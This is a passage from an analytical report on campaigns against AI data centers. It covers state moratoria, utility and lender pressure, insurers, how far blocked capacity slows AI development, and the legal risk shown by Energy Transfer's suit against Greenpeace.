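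Governments have begun to impose moratoria, or temporary bans on new projects. Maine's legislature passed one in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. New York's lawmakers approved a one-year halt in June (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide moratorium. It lasts up to a year and covers proposed sites able to draw at least 50 megawatts, unless the state had already accepted certain permit applications as complete (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*).

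Most limits on data centers are still local (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Some governments now act before a developer proposes a project. Cleveland has paused new standalone data centers, and *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes other governments writing rules in advance.

Campaigns can also work through utility commissions. American utilities have proposed about 200 new gas plants to meet the demand they expect from data centers, and Beyond Coal now fights these too. Grunwald reports that in Minnesota the campaign worked with regulators to get the utility Xcel to delay all but one small gas plant and build twice as much wind power as it had planned. This helps the climate but doesn't slow AI, because the data centers will still get their electricity.

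### Who lends to data centers

Developers of the largest projects borrow from banks and, increasingly, from investment funds. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion for its Louisiana site through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, and the bond manager PIMCO bought most of the debt. That autumn JPMorgan and MUFG led a $38 billion financing for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle would use to serve OpenAI.

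Some of these borrowers depend on outside money as heavily as coal companies did, but they can get it from more sources. When Blue Owl stayed out of a $10 billion Oracle site in Michigan in December 2025, Oracle said the developer had chosen another partner and the project was on schedule. Campaigners would probably have to persuade most of the big lenders at once, as they nearly did with coal. They would also be asking lenders to turn down a growing business, whereas coal was a small part of most banks' lending.

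Lenders mainly want to know whether the building will open on time and whether the tenant will pay. No prominent lender appears to have made a loan depend on how the tenant tests its AI models, though loan contracts are usually private. A bank could reasonably set such a condition, since a tenant that has to shut down its models after an accident may stop paying rent. But the bank cares only about accidents before the loan is repaid, and a tenant as rich as Meta could survive most of them.

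Insurers have paid more attention to AI risk, but mostly to avoid covering it. In late 2025 several of them asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A startup called AIUC instead insures AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, if they pass a safety audit. The audit requirement ties coverage to AI risk, but it applies to companies that sell or use agents, and the policies cover losses such as leaked data. Insurance works poorly for catastrophes because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, however many people die.

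### Slowing, moving and changing AI

Blocking a data center can leave developers with less computing power, lead them to build elsewhere, or lead them to change how they train and test models. AI safety groups care most about the third outcome, which building permits are least suited to bringing about.

The slowdown is smaller than the dollar figures suggest. Suppose the country's computing capacity is doubling every year and opponents block a tenth of a year's planned additions. If developers build none of the blocked capacity elsewhere, they end the year 5% below their planned total and reach it about four weeks late. If they build four-fifths of it elsewhere without delay, they reach the total less than a week late. A moratorium in one state mostly moves construction, while one covering most of the country would slow construction much more but also encourage developers to build abroad.

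Less computing power wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. A company short of computing power or money might cut safety research first. Still, a general shortage affects every developer that needs new sites, which partly answers Scott Alexander's worry that campaigns hurt only the most conscientious companies. It also gives governments more time to write rules, which is useful to people who think governments are close to writing them.

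Local officials have little power to change how companies train models. A zoning board can limit noise, water use and traffic, but a court would probably overturn a condition about safety tests because it exceeds the board's powers, and the board couldn't judge the test results. A state legislature could impose such a condition, but campaigners would have to lobby for a law. They could more realistically request that a state that already studies a site's power demand ask the operator to report how much of its computing goes to training new models.

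### Allies with different aims

Most opponents of data centers object to electricity prices, water use and noise. AI safety groups could join them anyway, as the Sierra Club joined Walmart and the hospitals in Oklahoma. Those allies didn't have to care about the climate, because closing the plant would have served their purposes too.

In campaigns against data centers, allies can get what they want without advancing the safety group's goal. If a developer pays for grid upgrades, recycles its water and installs quieter fans, many neighbors would drop their objections, and the company would still train the same models there. New York's plan already includes making developers contribute to the grid. Beyond Coal had less of this problem because closing the plant was often the cheapest way to satisfy people worried about their bills.

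The alliance is useful to groups that want delay, but much less useful to groups that want better testing. Groups that want testing would do better to offer the other opponents something, such as expertise on a developer's record of keeping promises, in return for support on a state safety law. They should also be open about their aims, because the developer can easily discredit everyone at the hearing if a group talks publicly about water but is privately concerned about extinction.

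### Energy Transfer's suit against Greenpeace

Campaigns against construction carry a legal risk, and the most expensive example is a lawsuit against Greenpeace. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people protested near the Standing Rock reservation against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The pipeline's developer, Energy Transfer, sued Greenpeace, and in March 2025 a North Dakota jury awarded the company more than $660 million for defamation, trespass and other wrongs. The judge, James Gion, later cut the award to $345 million.

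Energy Transfer argued that Greenpeace had trained and supplied protesters who broke the law, and had spread false claims, including that the company had deliberately destroyed sacred sites. It said this had delayed the pipeline and damaged its relations with banks. Greenpeace says it played a small part in protests led by Indigenous people, and accuses the company of trying to erase that leadership from history (Greenpeace, 2026). Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence critics through its cost. *Energy Transfer SLAPP case* (Smith, 2026) lists eight reasons why the group thinks the trial was unfair.

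On November 2, 2026, Judge Gion denied Greenpeace a new trial (KFGO, *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial*, 2026). He rejected its arguments about biased jurors (Bismarck Source, *Judge Refuses Second Trial in $345 Million Dakota Access Pipeline Lawsuit*, 2026), and Greenpeace can now appeal to the state supreme court. Its international organization is also suing Energy Transfer in the Netherlands under rules against SLAPPs, lawsuits meant to silence critics. Drugmand's *Greenpeace’s Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (2026) reported progress in that case in June.

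The case matters for campaigns aimed at lenders as well as building sites. Greenpeace International says its only involvement was signing an open letter, along with hundreds of other groups, that asked banks to stop funding the pipeline. If the verdict against it survives, signing such a letter will look much riskier. Testifying at a permit hearing is far safer, because American law strongly protects petitioning the government, though not trespass or deliberate lies.

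AI campaigners face an added legal risk because developers keep so much secret. Greenpeace greatly overestimated Apple's power demand and suffered only embarrassment. A group that wrongly accused a developer of skipping a safety test could end up in court, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to fight. In 2025, during a legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers then refused to cover the group.
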